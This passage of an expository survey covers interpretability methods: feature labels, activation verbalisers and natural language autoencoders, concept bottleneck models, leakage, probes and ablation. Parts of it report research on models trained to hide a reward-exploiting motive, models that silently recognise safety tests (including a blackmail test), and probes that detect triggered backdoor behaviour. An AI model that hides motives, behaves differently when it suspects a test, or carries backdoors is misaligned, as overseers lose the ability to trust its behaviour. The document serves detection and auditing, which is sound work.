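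Current pipelines still write labels in this way but often score them with simpler tests. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses several. In the detection test, an evaluator model receives a mix of random texts and texts that activate the feature, and decides which fit the label. If it accepts 18 of 20 activating texts and rejects 16 of 20 random ones, the score is the average of 90% and 80%, or 85%. In the clarity test, the evaluator writes texts to fit the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do.

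Suppose a feature is active only on mentions of honey. The label "food" does well on detection, since it fits every text about honey and few random texts, but it does badly on clarity because most texts about food don't mention honey. The label "honey in tea" does well on clarity but misses many texts that activate the feature. Neither test involves the model's output, so the researchers also amplify the feature or switch it off while the model continues a random text, and the evaluator judges whether the continuations fit the label.

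### Labels in a pattern language

Free-text labels are often long and vague. One began "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference". Boggust and colleagues replaced such labels with a language of patterns modelled on regular expressions, which programmers use to search text. Their label for the same feature is `[:symbol 54:]`. They developed the language by looking through thousands of features and adding a component whenever they found a recurring behaviour that it couldn't yet express.

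| Pattern | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | Words for colours, such as "red" and "blue" |
| `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | A time followed by "p.m." |
| `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" or "a daisy", since the question mark makes the colour optional |

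Another component restricts a pattern to a context. For example, colour words in the context of politics include "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple".

On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, the patterns were about as accurate as free text but shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two free-text methods. The researchers also labelled each of a set of features five times, using different samples of its activating texts. The patterns were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for free text. This consistency makes duplicate features easier to spot, but any restricted language would have an advantage in this comparison, because two free-text labels can mean the same thing in different words.

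In a study with 24 AI experts, each participant read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Patterns worked at least as well as free text for 9 of 12 features. With the "p.m." pattern, every participant included "p.m." in the activating phrases, while one reader of the free-text label took it to mean any time in the evening. But the pattern `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write a single word, such as "Monday", and the feature responded strongly only to days within full sentences. Patterns also don't help when a feature mixes unrelated things, because they become long lists of alternatives.

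### Inserting an activation into another model

A label sums up how one feature behaves across many texts. A verbaliser describes the whole activation that a model, called the target, computes at one point in a text.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, need no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target. The researcher runs the copy on a prompt containing a placeholder token and, at a chosen layer, replaces the placeholder's activation with one from the target. The copy then continues the text, for instance by answering a question about the placeholder. In the versions that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares, Patchscopes puts the target's activation in one placeholder, and SelfIE puts the same activation in five.

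An untrained copy has never received an activation from a later layer in this position. LatentQA therefore trains the verbaliser on questions with known answers. In one training example, a user asks the assistant for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation, but not its text, and learns to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

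Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* extends this approach to more varied training data, including classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. Torrielli, in *Activation Oracles*, an explainer with the same title, gives the sample prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this positive sentiment?" At each question mark in the first part, the method adds an activation v to the verbaliser's own activation h:

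h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v.

If h has length 10 and v has length 40, the method shrinks v to a quarter of its length before adding it. The method therefore adds activations from different layers and models at a comparable scale.

In one test, researchers fine-tune a model to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the oracle has to name the word from the model's activations. According to *Activation Oracles*, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that had access to the model's internals, and also recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that were not in the input text.

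### Does the description come from the activation?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers convey more than the input text. They call information privileged if one can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They used six kinds of factual question from earlier work, such as what currency a country uses. They compared verbalisers with the same language model given only the input text and the question.

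| Method | Average accuracy, Llama3 | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst even though its scoring was generous. The researchers inserted the activation at each layer of the verbaliser in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer.

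The table shows that these questions can't establish whether a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the input, but it doesn't prove that the verbalisers ignored the activations. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama3's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama3 model. That model's average accuracy was again 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

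To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin, a favourite food and other attributes. The verbaliser had no access to these biographies. The table shows accuracy for country of origin with Llama3.

| Invented people | Input text only | Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
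| Attributes shuffled among people | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Names and attributes both made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbaliser did well when it could infer the country from the name and failed otherwise, even though the target model had learned the facts in every case. When the target was trained on shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers from its activations matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

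Li and colleagues then trained the verbaliser on made-up people. The LatentQA-trained verbaliser's accuracy over the six attributes averaged 0.24 when the target had also been trained on such people and 0.27 when it had not. Guessing accounts for some of this accuracy, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a faithful verbaliser should have found no information about them in the second case. The biographical facts that activation oracles recovered suggest that broader training can overcome the failures in the table, but they don't rule out the verbaliser's answers coming from its own training in other cases.

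*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found similar problems in publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles gave confident but wrong answers. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle paraphrases the text near the activation. An earlier post on the work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that the oracle was barely better than chance at predicting whether the target model was about to answer A or B, with an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

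These problems have partial remedies. *Building Better Activation Oracles* uses training questions that the oracle can't answer by text inversion, among other changes, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell which answers to trust. For free-text answers to the secret-word task, the best guide was how much twenty sampled answers agreed with each other. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because an oracle that answers from its own knowledge can give the same wrong answer twenty times.

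### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which don't need questions with known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but its code is a passage of English instead of a list of amounts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation h into an explanation z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation, R(z). Training minimises the average over many activations of

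‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always returning h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the result is 0.7.

The verbaliser receives the activation at a placeholder in a fixed prompt and generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, takes this explanation as input. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's final activation into the reconstruction.

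Plain copies of the target model produced nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 was given snippets of text and summarised the features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

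The two parts are then trained together. Gradients can't pass back through a choice of words, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with below-average error more likely. If three explanations have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. The reconstructor learns to map the explanations to the original activations, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its earlier style. Joint training raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

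The loss doesn't require the explanations to mean what they appear to mean, so the two parts could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information lay in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar system and was less impressed with its explanations. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes them as often plausible but very lossy, and usually guesses about the surrounding text. Later work includes *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which compares its method with Oracle Lens. Oracle Lens describes activations in short phrases and can also map the phrases back to directions.

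### Editing an explanation

With the reconstructor, researchers can also change an explanation and observe the effect on the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit.

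The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original). They then changed the activation at the line break to

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. For example, an α of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation itself. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

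The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have just promoted that word. A second test avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token in the formula and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The underlying behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

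### A fault in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model responded in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. But the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

The researchers examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it did so, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence that the explanations were useful, because the finding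 didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this motive. AI agents had to discover the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

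It is harder to check whether a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it, because nobody can observe the right answer. The NLA's explanations showed signs of such recognition in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it was in a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% on real conversations. As an indirect check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and the signs became less frequent or stayed at the same level in all eleven. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but not as estimates of how often the model recognises one. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA's explanations showed signs of recognition in fewer cases than the model's written reasoning did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50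 tokens from each long response.

### Invented details

NLAs often invent details. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Another explanation, of a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details.

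Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their general themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims are more often true. The reconstructor helps only a little in telling true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

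These checks work only for claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the text. There is no such text for checking a claim that the model is planning to deceive a grader, and a method that produces made-up quotations might also describe plans the model doesn't have.

### What reconstruction and steering leave open

Training for reconstruction rewards the verbaliser for using the activation, which partly answers Li and colleagues. A remark that is the same for every activation doesn't help to rebuild any of them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but joint training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps.

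But reconstruction doesn't stop the verbaliser from restating the input, because the input determines the activation and a good enough account of the text lets the reconstructor rebuild it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It explained 0.64 of the variance, while an NLA that read activations from 12 positions explained about 0.8. A high score is therefore possible with little or no privileged information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main tests of informativeness.

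The verbaliser's own knowledge also remains a complication. In the audit of the altered Haiku model, the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the supposed biases. The agent's success shows that the NLA can bring this knowledge out, but not how much came from the particular activation and how much from the verbaliser's weights. This distinction may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model represented at one token.

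Steering shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a vector that affects the target, which Li and colleagues' question-answering tests could not show. But steering doesn't directly test the original explanation, because adding a vector for "mouse" might produce a mouse even if the activation had contained nothing about a rabbit. The explanation does have independent support in this case, because earlier work using other methods found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans the same rhyme in advance.

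### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Suppose a verbaliser describes honey's activation as "lemon" and lemon's as "honey". If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it will reconstruct both activations perfectly even though both descriptions are false.

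The MATS research project that tested the Carthage sentence came close to building such a system. In another experiment, the researchers had Claude write false summaries for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge how many of the resulting claims fitted the text.

| Warm start | Variance explained: after warm start | Variance explained: after joint training | Claims that fit the text: after warm start | Claims that fit the text: after joint training |
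|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although over 99% of its claims were false. One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, still explained 0.67 of the variance. The experiment used one small model and a small dataset, and the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are far more accurate. But that NLA explained less of the variance (0.61), so reconstruction scores are a poor guide to how accurate an NLA's claims are.

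*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) replaced one claim at a time in explanations with a fluent falsehood. A substitute for the reconstructor picked the matching activation out of 40 in 95.0% of trials with the original explanations and 94.9% with the altered ones. The falsehood increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for an explanation of a different activation.

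The change is so small partly because the reconstruction already differs from the true activation, and the false claim moves it almost at right angles to that error. If the error is 0.5 and the claim moves the reconstruction by 0.05 at a right angle, the new error is √(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.502. If the reconstruction had been perfect, the same movement would have raised the error from 0 to 0.05. False details might therefore raise the error more when the reconstructor is more accurate.

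So far, longer training hasn't had this effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but it rose in the MATS experiment with ordinary summaries. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but included more unsupported details. They limited the increase by rewarding explanations that capture a distribution of possible activations instead of a single point.

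Bazzani and Mossing instead had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague, because vague claims are rarely false. Doing it for only the last 50 steps made claims about the text substantially more accurate. This made the explanations less sensitive to concepts that the researchers injected into the activations, but caused little other loss.

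### Tests that the input text alone can't pass

Bazzani and Mossing also designed tests with Li and colleagues' question in mind. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, the period a passage of prose dates from, and an essay writer's native language. The model received either the text or an NLA's explanations of the model's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the explanations than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

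This is the best evidence so far that a verbaliser can reveal something that prompting the target doesn't. But the information was in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text directly. The comparison also doesn't show whether the activations already contained the answer or the verbaliser had learned to infer it during training.

Tests of this kind need controls for correct answers that appear by chance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret, so its appearance in descriptions of the model whose secret was "book" was weak evidence that the NLA had detected the secret.

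The hardest test was about why a model gave its answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model then answered wrongly, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge had to work out from the NLA's explanation whether the mark had influenced the answer. Scores rose during the first 100 steps of training but not afterwards, and none of the attempted improvements to the method clearly helped.

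A model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and had them predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

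## When does a readable representation explain a model's behaviour?

A readable representation explains a model's behaviour only if it describes something the output depends on. Researchers either train a model as usual and approximate it with readable rules, or build the model on readable features from the start.

### Rules for a trained network

In *Inducing Symbolic Rules from Entity Embeddings using Auto-encoders*, Ager, Kuželka and Schockaert (2016) used if-then rules to describe how a network's layers relate to each other. Starting from Derrac and Schockaert's 200-dimensional space of 15,000 films, they trained four denoising autoencoders in sequence, with hidden layers of 200, 100, 50 and 25 units. Each autoencoder receives a vector with random noise added and learns to rebuild the clean vector from its hidden layer, which becomes the next autoencoder's input. Noise and smaller layers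 force the network to rely on what many films have in common, so later layers tend to represent more general properties.

The activations of each hidden layer give every film a position in a new space. In each space, the researchers found directions with the review-based method and ranked the films along them. A standard rule learner, JRip, then used the rankings from one layer to predict which films rank highest on a direction in the next. One of its rules was

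IF Scares₂ AND Blood₂ AND NOT Funniest₂ THEN Gore₃.

The small numbers are the layers. A film meets the conditions if it is in the top 6% for "scares" and the top 8% for "blood", but outside the top 22% for "funniest". The rule covers 391 films and is wrong for 61 of them, so it is right 84% of the time.

Rules from successive layers can form a chain. For example, Emotions₃ and Journey₃ imply Adventure₄, and other rules define Emotions₃ and Journey₃ in terms of the second layer. But the labels can be obscure. One rule contains the condition NOT Amazon₂, which is hard to understand without knowing that the "Amazon" cluster also contains *vhs*, *copy* and *ago* and identifies old films.

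Ager and colleagues intended the rules to describe how properties of films are related, not how the network works, and they judged the rules by reading them. To explain the network with such rules, one would also have to measure how closely the rules match its behaviour.

### How 95% agreement can mislead

The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the stand-in gives the same output as the model:

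fidelity = (number of inputs x with s(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs),

where f is the model and s the stand-in. Accuracy, by contrast, compares outputs with the truth. If the model makes a mistake, a faithful stand-in makes the same one.

Suppose a network screens 1,000 recipes for nuts and rejects 40. An analyst approximates the network with the rule "reject a recipe if its title mentions nuts".

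| | Network rejects | Network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule rejects | 10 | 20 |
| Rule accepts | 30 | 940 |

The rule agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000 recipes, so its fidelity is 95%. But it reproduces only 10 of the network's 40 rejections, and the network accepts 20 of the 30 recipes that the rule rejects. A rule that accepted everything would have a fidelity of 96%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.26. Someone with a nut allergy cares mostly about the 40 rejections, so the analyst should report fidelity for those separately.

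Higher fidelity doesn't help us choose between two explanations if the test set lacks the inputs on which they differ. The rule "accept foods with a sweetness above 6" matched the dessert network on all four original foods but failed on the unripe banana.

### Classifiers over ranked qualities

Derrac and Schockaert needed no stand-in because they built classifiers directly on their readable directions. Their learner uses only the objects' rankings on these directions. A rule might be that a film is a horror film if it is scarier than *The Shining*, or that a wine is a savoury red if it is less sweet and less fruity than two particular wines. The learner adds up to five comparisons, one at a time, choosing the one that best separates members from non-members. It also learns rules for non-membership.

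A strict comparison would treat a film one place below *The Shining* as if it weren't scary at all. The researchers therefore also tried soft comparisons, in which a film y meets the condition "scarier than x" to the degree

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(x))/B)),

where r is the position in the ranking, counted from the least scary film, and B sets how gradual the change is. With B = 500, a film 500 places above *The Shining* meets the condition to degree 0.73, and a film 500 places below it to degree 0.27. A rule's score is the lowest degree among its conditions, multiplied by an estimate of the rule's accuracy. The classifier adds the scores of the five most accurate rules, counting rules for non-membership as negative, and accepts the film if the total is positive.

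These rules are faithful to the classifier because it uses them to make its decisions. The labels are the part most likely to mislead. If the direction labelled "scary" also ranks violent films highly, a reader who follows the calculation correctly will still misunderstand what it measures.

### Concept bottleneck models

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks. A concept bottleneck model has two parts:

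ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ).

The first part, g, converts an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for named concepts, such as "red wing" and "curved beak". The second part, f, predicts the species from these scores alone. Training requires examples labelled with both concepts and species. Researchers can train g on the concepts first and f afterwards, or train both together so that errors in predicting the species also change how g scores the concepts.

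The design lets a user correct the model. Suppose f scores species A as 2 × red wing and species B as 2 × curved beak, and g returns 0.6 for "red wing" and 0.7 for "curved beak". Species A scores 1.2 and species B scores 1.4, so the model predicts species B. If a birdwatcher sees that the beak is straight and sets "curved beak" to 0, the prediction changes to species A.

But a strict bottleneck discards everything that the concepts don't cover. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much this matters on the standard benchmark, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained classifiers only on the 112 concepts that annotators had marked in each photograph, not on the photographs. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept bottleneck models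 exceed 70%.

### Leakage

One reason for the difference is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name does not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

meaning that the predicted score for concept i has more mutual information with the label Y than the true value of the concept has. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, but the model tends to give 0.91 to one and 0.84 to the other. A reader sees "curved beak" in both cases, while f can use the decimals to tell the species apart.

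*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard bottleneck model on the annotations of individual photographs, and it reached 58.2%, 20.7 percentage points above their reference of 37.5%. Some of this gap may not be leakage. Only one person annotated each photograph, so the labels contain errors, and an image model may pick up shades of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label omits.

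Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the extra accuracy by training linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores. They also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector and shows the user a single score for it.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on the scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, labels per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
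| Embedding, labels per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Bottleneck, labels per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding, labels per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

When each photograph had its own labels, the embedding model was 15 points more accurate than the probe. A probe on the model's hidden vectors recovered the difference, so the model was using species information that the user couldn't see in the scores. Rounding the scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by a further 13 points.

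Rounding is a known remedy for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottleneck models that predict the label from rounded concepts. But the last two rows of the table show that rounding makes little difference when training uses labels per species. In this common practice, every photograph of a species gets the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, and each species has its own pattern of labels. A model can recognise the species by any means and then output its pattern, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs aren't visible. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so 95% accuracy in predicting them is a warning sign that the model is doing this.

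Saralajew and colleagues also limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. When the network could use the whole photograph, a probe on the concept scores identified the species with 72% accuracy. Limiting the network to patches 33 pixels wide reduced the probe's accuracy to 43%, which is close to the reference from the annotations, and reduced concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%. Training this restricted network on the species and the concepts together raised the probe's accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

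Even small patches didn't ensure that the scores depended on the right part of the bird. When labels were assigned to each species, many scores for the body, wings and tail depended on the head, which is especially useful for identifying species. Assigning labels to each photograph reduced this bias. The embedding model's concept scores barely depended on the relevant part. When the researchers blurred it, the score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species nevertheless changed in 19.4% of cases.

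A low leakage score doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its predictions either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures, with one training run each. An energy-based model had almost no leakage, at 0.0017 compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### When a correct correction makes things worse

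Leakage also affects corrections. If the "curved beak" score depends on the whole bird, f learns to treat the score as evidence about the species. A birdwatcher who corrects the score after looking at the beak gives f a number that describes only the beak, unlike the scores f was trained on.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

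η(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss before any correction).

A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse. This can happen without leakage if errors cancel. Suppose a model scores desserts as sweetness minus sourness and overestimates both by 2. It rates a banana (9, 4) instead of (7, 2), but the score of 5 is still correct. Correcting only the sweetness changes the score to 3, and correcting the sourness as well restores it to 5.

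Many recent models add an unnamed channel for information that the concepts lack. This channel can make the model's prediction worse even when a user fully corrects the concept scores. For example, if the sweetness score is always 2 too low for dried fruit, the channel may learn to add 2 to the total. Once a user corrects the sweetness score, the total is 2 too high.

Some leakage may still be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued that leakage is harmless if the representation retains the information the task needs and keeps each concept's information in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues later proved that the harm can be arbitrarily large even if the second condition holds exactly and the first comes as close as desired to holding.

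The proposed remedy is a training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. Combined with an older method that trains the model to perform well when all concepts are correct, it substantially reduced how often corrections did harm and how much harm they did, while the model predicted concepts and labels about as well as before. This matters in practice because a user faced with a hundred concepts will seldom check them all.

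### What a probe can establish

Most large models have no bottleneck, so analysts have to look for evidence inside them. They usually start with a probe, which can show that the activations contain a property but not that later layers use it. A powerful probe may itself compute the property from other information.

A control task helps to detect the second problem. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and computes

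selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 92% accuracy on sweetness and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of 7 points, so its success may come largely from its ability to fit almost any labels. A simpler probe with 88% and 52% has a selectivity of 36 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on sweetness. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a probe with one trained on random representations, and preferring simple probes that extract the property. They cite a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained network to any causal account the analyst chooses.

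Sometimes it is enough to know that a model's activations contain a piece of information. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models with a hidden harmful behaviour that is set off by a trigger. They took questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation for the answer "no" from the average for "yes". The resulting direction distinguished triggered inputs from others with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance). A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can use this direction even if nobody knows how the behaviour arises.

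### Removing a property

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and measure what changes. In amnesic probing, they train a linear probe with direction w and replace each activation h by

h′ = h − [(h·w)/‖w‖²] w.

The new activation has no component along w. Information about the property may remain in other directions, so one version of the method repeatedly trains a new probe and removes its direction too.

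The dessert network from the first section accepts a food if (sweetness − sourness)/√2 is above 2. The table shows the network's score before and after three changes. The averages, 5 for sweetness and 3.5 for sourness, come from the four original foods.

| Food (sweetness, sourness) | Original | Sweetness set to 0 | Sweetness set to 5 | Sourness set to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey (9, 1) | 5.66, accept | −0.71, reject | 2.83, accept | 3.89, accept |
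| Banana (7, 2) | 3.54, accept | −1.41, reject | 2.12, accept | 2.47, accept |
| Cucumber (2, 2) | 0.00, reject | −1.41, reject | 2.12, accept | −1.06, reject |
| Lemon (2, 9) | −4.95, reject | −6.36, reject | −2.83, reject | −1.06, reject |
| Unripe banana (7, 6) | 0.71, reject | −4.24, reject | −0.71, reject | 2.47, accept |

Setting sweetness to zero, as the formula does, makes the network reject honey and banana. If sweetness is set to the average instead, the network still accepts both but changes its decision on cucumber. Both changes remove all differences in sweetness between foods, yet they lead to different conclusions about how sweetness affects the network's decisions. A study therefore has to report the replacement value and, ideally, try several.

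A second difficulty is that an unchanged output is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property. In the last column, removing sourness changes none of the decisions on the four original foods, although the network uses sourness for every food. Only the result for the unripe banana shows that it does. In larger networks, other components can also make up for a removed one. For example, if one of the six neurons that promote words after "an" were removed, the others could compensate.

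### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues turn such tests into two scores. Let S be the part of the network under test and M a measure of how well the network performs the behaviour in question:

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(original).

For the dessert network, let M be the share of the five foods on which the decision matches the original network's. Replacing sweetness with zero gives it a necessity of 0.4, and replacing it with its average gives 0.2. Its sufficiency is 0.8, because keeping sweetness and replacing sourness with its average preserves four of the five decisions. Without the unripe banana in the test, the sufficiency would be 1, and the analyst would conclude that sweetness fully explains the network's decisions.

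Activation patching uses a value from another input instead of zero or an average. If we give cucumber honey's sweetness, it becomes (9, 2), with a score of 4.95, and the network accepts it. The same change to lemon gives (9, 9), with a score of 0, and the network still rejects it. Barez and colleagues describe a common measure of how much of the difference a patch recovers:

(patched score − original score) / (donor's score − original score).

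With honey as the donor, this measure is 0.88 for cucumber and 0.47 for lemon. Sweetness accounts for most of the difference between honey and cucumber, but less than half of the difference between honey and lemon. The measure becomes unstable when the two foods have nearly equal scores, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### When the intervention creates the effect

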